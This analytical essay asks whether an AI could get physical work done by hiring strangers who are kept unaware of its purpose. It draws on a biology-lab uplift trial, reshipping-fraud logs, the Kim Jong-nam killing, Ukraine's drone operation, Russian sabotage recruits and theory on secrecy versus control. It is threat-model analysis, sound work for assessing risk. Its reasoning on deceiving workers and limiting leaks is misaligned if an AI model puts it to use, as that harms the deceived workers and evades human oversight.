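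He distinguishes several kinds. An expert may be keeping a trick secret. He may not realise that the learner needs to be told something, while the learner doesn't know to ask. Some things have to be pointed out or felt. Some habits matter without either person noticing them, and the learner picks them up by working alongside the expert. People can also do some things, such as forming an acceptable sentence in their own language, without knowing how.

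An AI watching through camera glasses could correct a worker's bad grip on a tool before she knew to ask about it. It would have more trouble with habits that no expert has described, though it might discover some by comparing recordings of good and bad work.

Collins's second case shows how slowly this knowledge can spread. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that their sapphire crystals kept ringing for an unusually long time. Physicists usually measure this by the quality factor, which is higher the longer the ringing lasts. The Moscow group reported values up to 400 million, while nobody in the West had got above about 50 million. Much of the difficulty was in hanging the crystal from a thread without the thread draining its energy.

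In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, but the Glasgow team still couldn't get a high value. The Russian came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week of work they passed 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Missing skill explains only part of the 20-year delay, since Western scientists also doubted the Russian results.

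The Glasgow team kept going through months of failure because they had worked beside this man and trusted him. Another physicist told Collins that getting a helium–neon laser started takes so much patience that you would never believe it could work unless you already knew. If a worker doesn't know what the result should be and her first ten attempts fail, she can't tell whether the technique needs another week of practice or the instructions are wrong.

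Collins describes how a procedure that depends on tacit knowledge becomes routine as people understand it better, or as someone builds it into equipment that anyone can switch on. In *Nature* this year, scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described an automated laboratory in which AI agents plan and run molecular biology experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built the laboratory, prepared its materials, restocked it and dealt with a few equipment failures. The person who requests an experiment needs less skill only because others have already put theirs into the system.

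### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Collins's findings may be out of date, because his physicists had articles and telephones, while beginners now have video and can ask an AI about each step. The best test so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It was meant to inform policy on the misuse of biology, but its results also bear on whether AI can guide skilled manual work in general.

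The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, as many times as they liked. Participants knew what each task should produce, but had to work out the method and choose the materials. The assessors didn't know which group each result came from.

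The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

AI may still have helped with parts of the work. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. When they split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

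The team later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large improvement.

The trial had little power to show whether AI helped because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the outside forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A co-author of the study, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what AI can do outside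 them.

The low completion rate illustrates how dependent steps compound. Across the two groups, 95 people grew the cells, but only nine of them also completed the other two core tasks. The trial was also easier than a whole project would have been, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or combine the separate results into one finished product.

One result counts against tacit knowledge as a barrier. The researchers expected beginners to find growing cells hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without AI succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a good result looks like.

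### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best ones. If the beginners failed because they couldn't carry out good instructions, a better model may not help much.

For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI models to find out. They looked at one core task in which people had to choose the right materials on a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 went on to succeed, which looked like a failure of hand skill.

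But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Of the 60 people who requested anything, only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. So as many as 41% of those with a workable plan may have carried it out, roughly double the 21% from the original count. Rodriguez and his colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they had found and handle badly worded questions better.

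If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who recognised a good plan may also have been better with their hands. Better advice would have removed one large cause of failure, but more than half of the people who had a workable plan failed anyway.

That reanalysis was not a new trial, and there is still no published result from a comparable trial with 2026 models. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to warn against relying on inexperience as a safeguard, partly because some work needs only basic skills. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI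 delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1% in the laboratory. The survey measures what companies have noticed, which may lag behind what the models can do.

Laboratory beginners also had to know what to ask. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. At the bench, beginners may have the relevant facts in front of them but never give them to the AI. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture.

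Medical advice has the same problem. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a doctor describes a trial in which chatbots usually identified the relevant condition when given a written case directly. Members of the public who consulted the same chatbots were no better at deciding where to seek care than people who didn't use them, and were worse at naming the condition. The chatbot users left out details and sometimes overlooked the right answer when the chatbot gave it.

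An AI employer could do better than these chatbots because it would control the conversation. It could require a photograph at every step and refuse to continue without one. The trials therefore don't measure the best work a beginner could do under an AI's direction.

In other ways they make the AI scenario look easier than it would be. The participants had the right equipment, 156 hours to practise and a clear statement of what success looked like. A gig worker working at home for an afternoon has none of these, and one who doesn't know what the job is can't look up a video of the finished result.

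### Hiring people who already have the skill

An AI doesn't have to train anybody. It can hire an optician, which is what most people who need a mirror would do.

As an invented example, suppose one beginner in six could polish a usable telescope mirror in the 156 hours that the laboratory trial allowed, while an optician would take 40 hours and succeed nine times in ten. Hiring ten beginners would give an employer an 84% chance of getting at least one good mirror, but the employer would have to pay for 1,560 hours of work and then find out which mirrors were good. The optician would be the better choice even at twenty times the hourly rate. Beginners would have to be much better, or experts much more expensive, to reverse this result.

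In a study of 78 employees at a trading company, AI helped people take on office work outside their own field but did not bring novices up to the level of experts (Rand 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*). Experts probably have a larger advantage in polishing a mirror than in writing an article, since the AI can't do any of the polishing.

Hiring experts therefore answers much of the objection about tacit knowledge, but an expert's skill may not cover a new design. The physicists Collins studied were experts in lasers and still needed to see this one. Some knowledge also belongs to a group more than to any member of it, as Collins argues in a later book reviewed by Taber (2013). An optician now working alone for a stranger, for example, may have relied on a colleague to notice when the polish was going wrong.

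Experts are also more likely to ask what the work is for, though there seems to be little direct research on this. An optician who receives an order for a curved mirror sees what a beginner would miss, that the order could fit several different mirrors and the right one depends on the use. A shaving mirror can be thousands of times less accurate than a telescope mirror, and costs correspondingly less. The optician may also ask what will hold the mirror, since a badly supported one can bend out of shape.

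Collins describes how experts at an American laboratory checked even very good instructions before following them. The instructions were in an unusually detailed article on the TEA laser that eventually appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. After deciding to follow it, the laboratory first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. After the call, it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to have an outside firm machine them.

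That firm may not have needed to know anything about lasers, but the laboratory had to know enough to see which number to question. An AI with enough knowledge of optics could do the laboratory's part and send the optician a complete specification, so she would have fewer questions. But a curved mirror with a one-metre focal length, accurate to a small fraction of the wavelength of light, has few uses, and the optician will probably guess from the order that somebody is building a telescope.

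## Parcel-forwarding fraud: a logistics chain staffed by people who were deceived

Someone paid to relabel parcels can infer much less about the purpose of the work than an optician who receives an order for a mirror. In a reshipping scam, people answer an advertisement for part-time work at home, then receive parcels, photograph the contents and post them to another address. They don't know that thieves bought the goods with stolen payment cards. The employer gives all the instructions through a website and never meets them. This is probably the closest measured case to the AI scenario, because it is a physical operation managed remotely for months.

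Hao, Borgolte and colleagues (2015), in *Drops for Stuff*, analysed records from seven of these websites, covering parts of 2010 to 2015. The records included parcel logs, workers' applications and messages between workers and managers. The researchers worked closely with the FBI and American postal investigators.

The operators and card thieves in these schemes know they are fraudulent. An operator recruits the workers and rents them out to the thieves, who choose the goods and later sell them, mostly in Russia. The workers are the only people in the chain who handle the parcels without being told what the business is, but not all of them are wholly deceived. The journalist Brian Krebs, a co-author of the study, told a reader in the comments on a later article on his site, KrebsOnSecurity (2023), that most seemed drawn by easy money and weren't asking too many questions.

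### Twenty-two parcels a day

Four of the seven sites had detailed parcel logs.

| Site | Period covered | Parcels | Workers | Card thieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 months | 1,960 | 82 (incomplete) | 49 |
| B | 9 months | 1,493 | 8 (incomplete) | 71 |
| C | 9 months | 5,996 | 881 | 108 |
| F | 2 months | 991 | 53 | 41 |

The worker counts for A and B are too low because most of their parcels had no worker's name attached. Hao and colleagues suspect that the operators deleted those workers from the database.

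Site C handled about 22 parcels a day, a volume that a small post room could have managed. It used 881 people in nine months, or roughly 100 new ones a month, because the average worker forwarded about seven parcels.

The logs come from sites whose records investigators could obtain, and those sites may not be typical. Hao and colleagues estimate that a site usually ships 1,000 to 10,000 parcels a year, and they mention reports of others that ship close to 50,000.

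### Gone before the first payday

A new worker usually got a first parcel within a few days of signing up. About 30 days after that parcel, the operator stopped answering and closed the worker's account, just before the first month's pay was due. Site A had promised $2,500 a month.

One worker at site A asked on his second day when he would get his first cheque. He asked again on day 30, and the operator told him he would have it by the end of Monday. He kept forwarding parcels, and on day 35 the operator told him to send off everything he still had if he wanted to be paid. He asked once more on day 36 and got no reply. Hao and colleagues found several similar exchanges and no message showing that any worker had been paid.

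The workers lost their wages. Some operators also used the identity documents from job applications to open bank accounts in the workers' names, and some workers came under police investigation.

Hanford lost a fifth of its builders in its worst month, and the army treated this as an emergency. The reshipping operators, by contrast, chose to drop nearly all their workers every month. The 30 days therefore measure how long an operator kept a worker, not how long a deceived person takes to become suspicious or give up.

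Some people would clearly have stayed longer. The man at site A was still working on day 35. Kareem, a young man in Maryland, had been forwarding iPads and watches for several weeks when he learned from an interview with Krebs that he would probably never be paid. Others leave much sooner. World Journal's *僅收發包裹月入4200元 女子以為找到理想工作 結果*, a Chinese-language newspaper report, describes Heather Christie, a mother near San Diego who expected $4,200 a month. She began to have doubts after handling her first parcel, stopped accepting deliveries and went to the police. It is still unclear whether her parcels contained stolen goods.

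High turnover here is mostly a result of the fraud on the workers, and only partly of their ignorance. An AI with money would not have to cheat its workers, so its turnover might be much lower. At site A, the promised $2,500 for the average worker's five parcels comes to $500 a parcel. On the paper's revenue estimate, the goods in each parcel were worth about $940, and the operator's share was at most half of that, or $470, so paying everyone would have cost more than the operator earned. An employer who meant to pay would not have offered so much for so little work.

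### What it costs to run

The operators had to advertise constantly. KrebsOnSecurity describes a leak from a later service, SWAT USA Drop, which listed more than 1,200 workers in the United States in 2023. The service also let its workers go after about a month, and it marked workers who had quit or were about to lose their jobs as "going to die" on its screens. It regularly paid for advertising.

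Operators still seem to have found applicants fairly easily. Hao and colleagues counted about one worker for every 9,100 residents in Georgia, where the rate was highest, so the operators had hardly begun to use up the supply of potential recruits.

Recruitment continues. In November 2026, Dasic reported for the security firm Malwarebytes that lookalike Amazon sites were advertising remote jobs with the signs of a reshipping scam (*"Amazon" job offer promises $5,000 a month*, 2026). The sites were registered between 23 July and 26 October, according to CyberSec24's *Fake Amazon Job Sites Show Signs of Reshipping Scam* (2026). Malwarebytes did not follow any parcels, so this is evidence only of recruitment.

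The available totals cover every kind of job scam, so reshipping's share of their growth is unknown. The Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, received 22,000 complaints about job scams in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, according to WCPO's *Better Business Bureau warns of surge in AI job scams* (2026). The Bureau says AI has made it easier to impersonate real companies, which would make recruiting cheaper. Reported losses to business and job scams rose from $90 million in 2020 to $501 million in 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited in AARP's *How to Steer Clear of Work-From-Home Job Scams*.

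Parcels also went missing. Hao and colleagues don't report what share, which would be the most useful figure here, but they do report the compensation. If a worker with no bad record kept a parcel, the operator gave the card thief free shipping on the next one or up to 15% of the item's value. If the authorities seized it, the thief got nothing. Thieves could also pay extra for a worker no one else was using, which suggests that reliability varied and that thieves would pay for more of it.

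Supervising such simple work took a surprising number of messages. Site A's records list 1,889 messages and 1,960 parcels, or nearly one message per parcel, though some were to and from the card thieves. Site E's records contain 11,596 messages over 12 months, about 32 a day. Workers wrote about labels, problems at the post office and their pay.

Christie had to log in 17 times a week, report each delivery within three hours and forward it the same day. After she stopped, she kept getting calls and emails asking her not to refuse parcels. SWAT employed people to redirect parcels by phone and paid contractors to test workers' honesty by sending them fake jewellery. Those tests resemble Holmstrom's occasional checks backed by a heavy penalty. The workers had more to lose than the man who dug the shallow footings, because the operator held copies of their identity documents.

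Supervision is the cost that an AI with cheap managers would reduce most, at least where a message is enough to solve the problem.

### Half the value of a laptop

The largest payment went to the operator. Site A took 40–50% of the value of an Apple laptop, 35% for cameras and 25% for a pushchair. Site B, which handled cheaper goods such as clothes, charged $50 to $70 a parcel.

In an example from KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a thief pays $10 for a stolen card and uses it to buy goods worth $1,100. He pays about $550 to the operator and $100 for postage. The goods sell in Russia for $1,400, which leaves him about $740. Moving one box through an unwitting worker therefore costs him about $650, most of it for the use of someone else's workforce.

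That fee is a poor measure of what coordination costs, because much of it was profit. SWAT's accounts showed expenses of tens of thousands of dollars a month, while each of its two owners routinely made more than $100,000. IT World Canada cites research by the technology company HPE on a site that handled $1.5 million of goods in 2015, of which the operator kept $1 million as profit. That two-thirds share is higher than any Hao and colleagues found, so HPE may have counted differently or studied an operator that took a larger cut. Either way, the operators could easily afford to pay for mistakes.

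Hao and colleagues estimate that goods worth $1.8 million a year passed through site A and more than $7.3 million through site C. They call this revenue and say most of site C's was profit, but the operator and the thieves had to share it. If site C charged between a quarter and a half of the goods' value, as site A did for the goods above, its operator received between $1.8 million and $3.7 million a year.

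The estimate of $1.8 billion a year for all such scams is much less certain. It relies on a method biologists use to count animals, in which they mark one catch, release it and see how many marked animals turn up in the next. During the seven months when the records of sites A and C overlapped, 761 cardholders were victims at site A and 3,569 at site C, and three appeared at both. This implies about 905,000 victims in seven months, or 1.55 million a year, with an average loss of $1,157. The result depends heavily on the size of the overlap, since four shared victims would have reduced the total to about $1.3 billion and two would have raised it to $2.7 billion.

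### Why a lost parcel hardly matters

In Krebs's example, a parcel that disappears costs the thief at most $110, for the card and the postage, if he owes no fee on it. A parcel that arrives earns him a profit of $740, so he would break even if only 13 parcels in every 100 arrived. Few honest businesses could survive losing close to that share of their goods, but the shops, banks and cardholders paid for his, and the workers worked unpaid.

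The Existential Risk Observatory imagined an AI that steals the money it needs, and such an AI could be just as careless about waste. But cheap inputs would not have been enough if the work had been harder to divide. Each parcel was independent, so if Kareem had kept an iPad, every other iPad would still have reached Moscow. The next worker could do the same job after reading the same page of instructions. In a snapshot of site A with 47 workers and 38 card thieves, most workers served several thieves, and one worker could easily replace another.

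A missing parcel is also easy to notice, because it has a tracking number and the buyer knows whether it came. The detection rate for this kind of failure is close to 100%, even without an inspector who understands the goods. The worker's photograph is a good enough check on the contents because anyone can recognise an iPad. In the greenhouse, by contrast, the chance of success depended mainly on faults that nobody caught.

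The workers added nothing to the quality of the goods either. Apple's engineers and factories had done the difficult work before the box reached Maryland, and Kareem only had to forward it undamaged.

### The same workers and a telescope

Suppose the school's AI uses forwarders like these to bring together ten parts for its telescope, and one parcel in five goes missing (an invented rate). If the parts are standard ones from a shop, the losses are a minor problem, because the AI can reorder whatever is missing. It pays for an average of 12.5 parcels instead of ten.

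A thief who loses an iPad can buy an identical one. Losing the parcel that contains the hand-polished mirror is worse, because the optician has to spend another 40 hours on a new one and everyone whose work depends on it has to wait. If the new mirror doesn't suit the tube that the driller made for the old one, the AI needs a new tube as well.

Monthly turnover would also do far more damage to a project that needs skilled workers than to parcel forwarding. If everyone left after 30 days, the greenhouse's eight skilled posts would need 40 replacements in six months instead of about five. A new forwarder is useful within days, but someone learning to polish a mirror may leave before producing a good one.

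Reshipping is therefore good evidence that an AI could get finished parts carried between strangers who don't know what the parts are for. Many projects need this, and software cannot do it by itself. Reshipping is very weak evidence that an AI could get such people to make or assemble the parts, since none of the 881 people at site C had to do either.

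## Secret state operations that used uninformed or barely informed helpers

An intelligence service may get only one attempt at an operation, with hostile police looking for it, while a reshipping operator who loses a parcel can try again the next day. Some services have still used uninformed helpers. This section compares three operations because their helpers did very different work and knew different amounts about it: the killing of Kim Jong-nam in Malaysia in 2017, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in 2025, and the sabotage in Europe that Western officials attribute to Russia.

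### Two helpers and four supervisors

Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's ruler, died after two women accosted him at Kuala Lumpur airport on 13 February 2017. Khaosod English's *2 Women Plead Not Guilty in N. Korean Scion's Assassination* (2017) reports that Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, denied murder. They said they believed they were playing a harmless prank for a hidden-camera show.

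The women's lawyers described paid work before that day. Huong's lawyer said a North Korean suspect recruited her two months before the killing (Associated Press, *Vietnamese recruited 2 months before Kim Jong Nam's murder*), and the defence said she had practised two weeks beforehand (Radio Free Asia, *Video Shows Kim Murder Suspect Playing Prank in Hanoi, Defense Says*). Aisyah's lawyer told the court that a suspected North Korean agent had paid her for several pranks in the preceding weeks (The Sun, Malaysia, *Kim Jong-Nam murder suspect 'hired for multiple pranks'*). South Korea's spy agency described a five-year plot, but that presumably includes years before anybody approached the women.

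Prosecutors said four North Koreans who fled the country were also involved. If all four were supervising, a job that took only moments used two informed men for each woman, and probably other informed people as well.

The prosecutors did not accept that the women were unwitting, and in August 2018 the judge said he was not persuaded by the prank defence either. Ng reported for the Associated Press that the judge found enough evidence to infer a "well-planned conspiracy" between the women and the four men, and told the women to begin their defence. In 2019 prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against Aisyah, and Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser offence of causing injury, so no verdict settled what either woman had known.

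The case is evidence about unwitting workers only if the women were telling the truth. If they were, it resembles Yudkowsky's illustration, in which one deceived helper does one short job. The organisers had no results to combine, and the women could do the job without understanding it.

Even if the women's account is true, the operation is a poor model for an AI that works only by message, because someone met Huong in person and she had two months to get used to the work. Working this way also exposed the organisers, since the police soon had both women in custody and an unwitting worker has no reason to protect people she didn't know were using her.

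### Five lorries and eighteen months

On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian airfields with more than 100 drones that lorries had carried across Russia. The SBU says the attack destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft.

The truck drivers in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb did not know they were carrying drones. President Zelensky has confirmed this, according to The Insider's *Russian truck drivers who unknowingly transported Ukrainian drones during Operation Spiderweb* (2026). The Insider's *Court frees drivers whose trucks were used in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb attacks* (2026) reports that some drivers worked for a business registered to a man named Artyom Timofeyev, while others knew him only as a customer with an ordinary load.

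The helpers' ignorance did little to reduce the quality of their work, for the same reason that the cell-labellers on Mechanical Turk could do theirs without knowing the medical context. A lorry driver already knows how to drive, so he needs only an address and a date, and he drives in much the same way whatever his cargo.

Informed people did the demanding work, which took about a year and a half. Timofeyev and his wife Ekaterina passed lie-detector tests, then set up the freight company, hired the drivers, ran a warehouse and assembled the equipment. Russian investigators are looking for a third organiser. Operators in Ukraine controlled the drones. Only a few people knew the whole plan, according to Charter 97's *Polygraph, Legend And Escape* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

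Some skilled workers were partly uninformed. Vasyl Malyuk, who headed the SBU, has said that the people who made the drones did not know which operation the drones were for. But they presumably knew that they were making drones.

The Timofeyevs are a good example of remote instruction. He was a former DJ and she was a tattoo artist, yet they did the assembly by following instructions from specialists in Ukraine. An AI could presumably write such instructions too. But the couple knew the purpose, had months to get things right, and could describe problems to the specialists without hiding what they were assembling.

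Ukrainian News' *Drones for Operation Spiderweb were almost exposed by accident*, which draws on the same Wall Street Journal investigation, describes three things that went wrong with the drivers.

The first was that the attack took place about three weeks late. The SBU had planned to begin on 9 May, but some of the drivers were drunk after a run of public holidays. They thought they were delivering small wooden houses, so they had no reason to believe that the exact week mattered. If they had known the plan, they might have stayed sober, but they might also have refused to go.

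Then one driver discovered the cargo while on the road and phoned Timofeyev in a panic. Timofeyev did not know what to tell him and contacted the SBU, where Malyuk himself thought of an innocent explanation. The driver accepted it and sent a photograph to show that the load was secure again. Reassuring one lorry driver had taken up the time of the head of a national security service. An AI would have plenty of attention for such calls, but the operation also depended on the driver calling his boss before anyone else.

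The SBU also lost a lorry. It was telling another driver, Vasily Pytikov, how to fix a connection problem when he stopped answering. He died when his cargo exploded, and one of the five targeted airfields escaped attack. It isn't clear whether his attempted repair had anything to do with the explosion.

The operation could tolerate losing one lorry in five because the lorries, like the reshippers' parcels, did not depend on one another, so the other four could still reach their airfields.

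The surviving drivers say that once they saw the drones, they called the police and tried to shoot the drones down. Video shows them trying to knock the drones out of the air. They stopped cooperating as soon as they understood the purpose, but by then the SBU needed nothing more from them. The same discovery would have been much more damaging in a project with 30 steps left.

It would also be harder to find such drivers a second time, because Russian hauliers who have followed the cases against earlier helpers have a strong reason to look inside their loads. The four surviving drivers spent a year and four months in detention before a Moscow court released them this September, and they still face charges, according to Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026). Prosecutors had found the evidence insufficient after an investigation that filled more than 90 volumes. Eight people are serving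 life sentences over the 2022 explosion on the Kerch Bridge, though they say they thought they were arranging an ordinary shipment, and Malyuk has supported their claim.

### Recruits who knew the work was criminal

The third operation relied on far more helpers. In December 2025, the Associated Press' *Russia is trying to overwhelm Europe with its sabotage campaign* counted 145 incidents since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine that Western officials linked to Russia, its proxies or its ally Belarus. They included vandalism, arson and cyberattacks. The Russian government denies any connection.

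The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a separate list, which had 151 incidents and 172 known perpetrators by February 2026. ICCT's *More of the Same* (2026) reports that about 95% of the perpetrators had no formal link to Russian intelligence. Money was the most important motive, and 44 had criminal records. Recruiters often started people on small, very low-paid tasks and worked up to serious ones.

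Notes from Poland's *Poland is primary focus of Russian sabotage, finds international report* (2026) reports that recruiting over the messaging service Telegram is easy and cheap. A remote employer gives orders to strangers and pays them when they deliver, which is very close to how an AI would use gig workers.

But many of these recruits understood what they were being paid to do. Some, especially the youngest, did not know that Russia was the client, but a person who takes money to set fire to a restaurant knows that the job is arson. The campaign is therefore useful evidence about whether an employer can control people from a distance, but much weaker evidence about what happens when they don't understand the work.

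How often they failed depends on whether failure means a foiled plot or a prosecution. Of the 110 plots in the ICCT and GLOBSEC list by July 2025, the saboteurs carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21, or 19%, according to DW. Prosecutors had brought charges or won convictions in about a quarter of the 59 incidents counted in March 2025 by the Associated Press' *Western officials say Russia is behind a campaign of sabotage across Europe*.

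Neither figure measures how often the workers failed. The count omits recruits who take an advance and disappear, and those who bungle the job so badly that nobody notices, which would make 19% too low as a failure rate. Many of the 89 plots that went ahead also achieved very little, and the Associated Press found that most known acts had caused minimal damage. On the other hand, successful sabotage may be mistaken for an accident. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected attempts in 2025, and investigators rarely identify who was responsible.

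Individual cases suggest the work was often poor. The Associated Press describes a Moldovan man who attacked a restaurant in Estonia, a country he had never visited. A camera filmed him running away with his arm on fire. He and his accomplice crossed three countries before police caught them in Italy.

Trying again did not always help. ICCT describes a network that sent two men to attack a factory in Lithuania and then two more, who failed to carry out their task. It also sent a fifth man to inspect the damage and used a sixth as an intermediary. The network had the kind of redundancy and inspection the greenhouse needed, but it used at least six people to attempt one job.

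The recruits, whom analysts often call "disposable", were also less isolated than that word implies. About 90% acted with at least one other person, and friends did much of the recruiting. Many orders passed through a middle layer of recruiters, who often had criminal connections. Polish prosecutors accuse one Russian man of coordinating at least 30 operatives. The intelligence services therefore had help from people who could judge a recruit in person, which an AI posting advertisements would not automatically have.

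The campaign still benefited Russia despite these problems. Officials told the Associated Press that it costs Russia next to nothing, while the head of one large European intelligence service said that investigating it takes as much of his agency's time as terrorism does. In RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance, says that even failed attacks create fear and drain security resources. An employer who benefits even from failures can tolerate much less reliable workers than someone who wants a telescope and gains nothing from a failed attempt to make one.

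Russia nevertheless seems to want better workers for its more serious operations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026) reports that, according to Poland's internal security agency, Russian services relied mainly on people hired online for a single job in 2023. The agency says that in 2024 and 2025 they put more emphasis on complex cells drawn from organised crime, preferred former soldiers and police officers, and did more training inside Russia.

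This is evidence that one-time recruits were not good enough for demanding work, since an employer satisfied with them would have had little reason to train others. It isn't conclusive, because Russia's aims may have grown and the police may have become better at catching amateurs. Poland opened 69 espionage investigations in those two years, as many as in the previous 33, and arrested 62 people. An employer can easily replace recruits only while new ones keep coming forward.

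### Why control leaves traces

All three operations faced what the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), considers the central problem for violent underground groups. Leaders need to control their agents, but the tools they use to do so create weaknesses that a government can exploit. For example, leaders use reports to keep track of what agents have done, but police who find a report learn the same information.

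Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, describe how al-Qaeda's military commander reprimanded a colleague who had received 75,000 rupees for his family's air tickets, spent 40,000 and kept the rest. The commander could complain only because somebody had kept accounts. Keeping records did serious harm to the Basque group ETA. French police seized a large collection of its documents in 1986 and used them in a series of damaging raids. The next year they arrested one of its leaders, who was carrying a chart of the organisation.

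Shapiro and Siegel explain why such groups keep writing things down. A leader can't tell from a single failure whether the agent was lazy or unlucky (a problem called hidden action), so he needs a record of many jobs. Underground groups also have few possible recruits, so they have to discipline bad agents instead of dismissing them. And when the police catch a manager, the group loses everything he remembers about his agents unless he recorded it.

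The two researchers checked how common this was in 90 memoirs by former members of terrorist groups. Fifty-seven described significant conflicts between leaders and members, and 25 mentioned monitoring that put the group's security at risk. The true shares may be higher, because memoirists have reasons to leave out both quarrels and paperwork.

An earlier paper, Shapiro's *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (2008), has a model that is even closer to the AI scenario. The leader knows the best action, θ, and the agent does not, whereas in most principal-agent models the agent knows something the principal doesn't. The leader can send a message about θ, but each message makes the authorities more likely to discover the plan. The agent may also prefer a different action, θ − d. Even if d is zero, so that both want the same thing, the leader still has to choose between an agent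 who knows too little and a plan that is easier to detect.

The risk of a leak adds up quickly as more people are told. Suppose the greenhouse in the earlier example is a surprise for the school, and each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of revealing the secret. Telling the workers the purpose raised the maximum chance of a sound greenhouse from 36% to 61%. But the chance that all 50 keep the secret is also 61% (0.99⁵⁰), so the chance of a sound greenhouse that is still a surprise is at most 37%, hardly better than telling nobody.

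If each person's chance of letting it slip is one in a thousand, the figure is 58%, and telling them is clearly worthwhile. But a principal can seldom know that chance in advance. The decision also depends on how much secrecy is worth, since some projects, such as a greenhouse, still work after everyone has heard about them.

### The trade-off in the three operations

| | Kim Jong-nam | Spider's Web | Russian recruits |
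|---|---|---|---|
| Informed people | Four, according to prosecutors | Two or three organisers in Russia, plus staff in Ukraine | Intelligence officers and some of the recruiters |
| Helpers | Two | Five drivers | 172 known perpetrators, a few of them informed |
| What the helpers knew | Disputed | Nothing about the cargo | Often that the work was criminal, but not always who wanted it |
| Preparation | Two months after recruiting Huong | About 18 months | Often little for a single job |
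| What went wrong | Both helpers caught and four suspects identified | Three-week delay, cargo discovered, one lorry lost | 19% of the plots foiled by mid-2025, little damage from most |

On the ground, there were about two informed people per helper in Malaysia and one for every two drivers in Russia. If the Polish charges are right, one coordinator in the sabotage campaign handled at least 30 people. These ratios can't be compared exactly, because nobody outside the services knows how many people worked on each operation at headquarters. Supervision was closest in Malaysia, where the helpers had one brief task that had to go right, and loosest in the sabotage campaign, where the organisers could tolerate many mistakes. Three cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect from Shapiro's argument.

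The killing of Kim Jong-nam best fits this pattern. If the women who carried it out were unwitting, the organisers got control by meeting and preparing them in person, but that contact also gave the women something to tell the police.

The SBU mostly avoided the trade-off by asking the drivers only to deliver a load. They didn't need to share its aims or show initiative, so it had little to tell them and little to monitor. The trade-off returned when something went wrong. The SBU had to give the frightened driver an answer, and he could have shown every call and photograph to somebody else. The SBU accepted the risk of informing the people who had to do difficult work. It tested the Timofeyevs beforehand, and they left for Kazakhstan days before the attack.

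Russia began at the other extreme, with cheap recruits whom its officers barely controlled, but has since tightened its control. Shapiro's argument implies that the new cells should do better work but reveal more when the police catch a member. There isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether either is true.

His theory is about people who had joined a cause, so it doesn't fully apply to gig workers. The drivers wanted their wages and had no opinion about which airfield to attack. The main risks were that they would be careless or find out about the operation. An employer of strangers also has far more possible recruits than ETA had. It can drop a bad worker after one job, as the reshipping operators did, without keeping a record of his faults. For simple tasks, an AI might therefore face a milder form of the dilemma than a terrorist group does.

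In a review of Shapiro's book, Marone (2014) asks whether the trade-off is also less rigid than Shapiro claims. He points to a reorganisation of the Provisional IRA in the late 1970s that made the group more secure and efficient without a large loss of control. Shapiro concedes that this seems to contradict his framework, and attributes it to new "organizational technology", which he considers rare. Marone objects that Shapiro never explains what this technology is.

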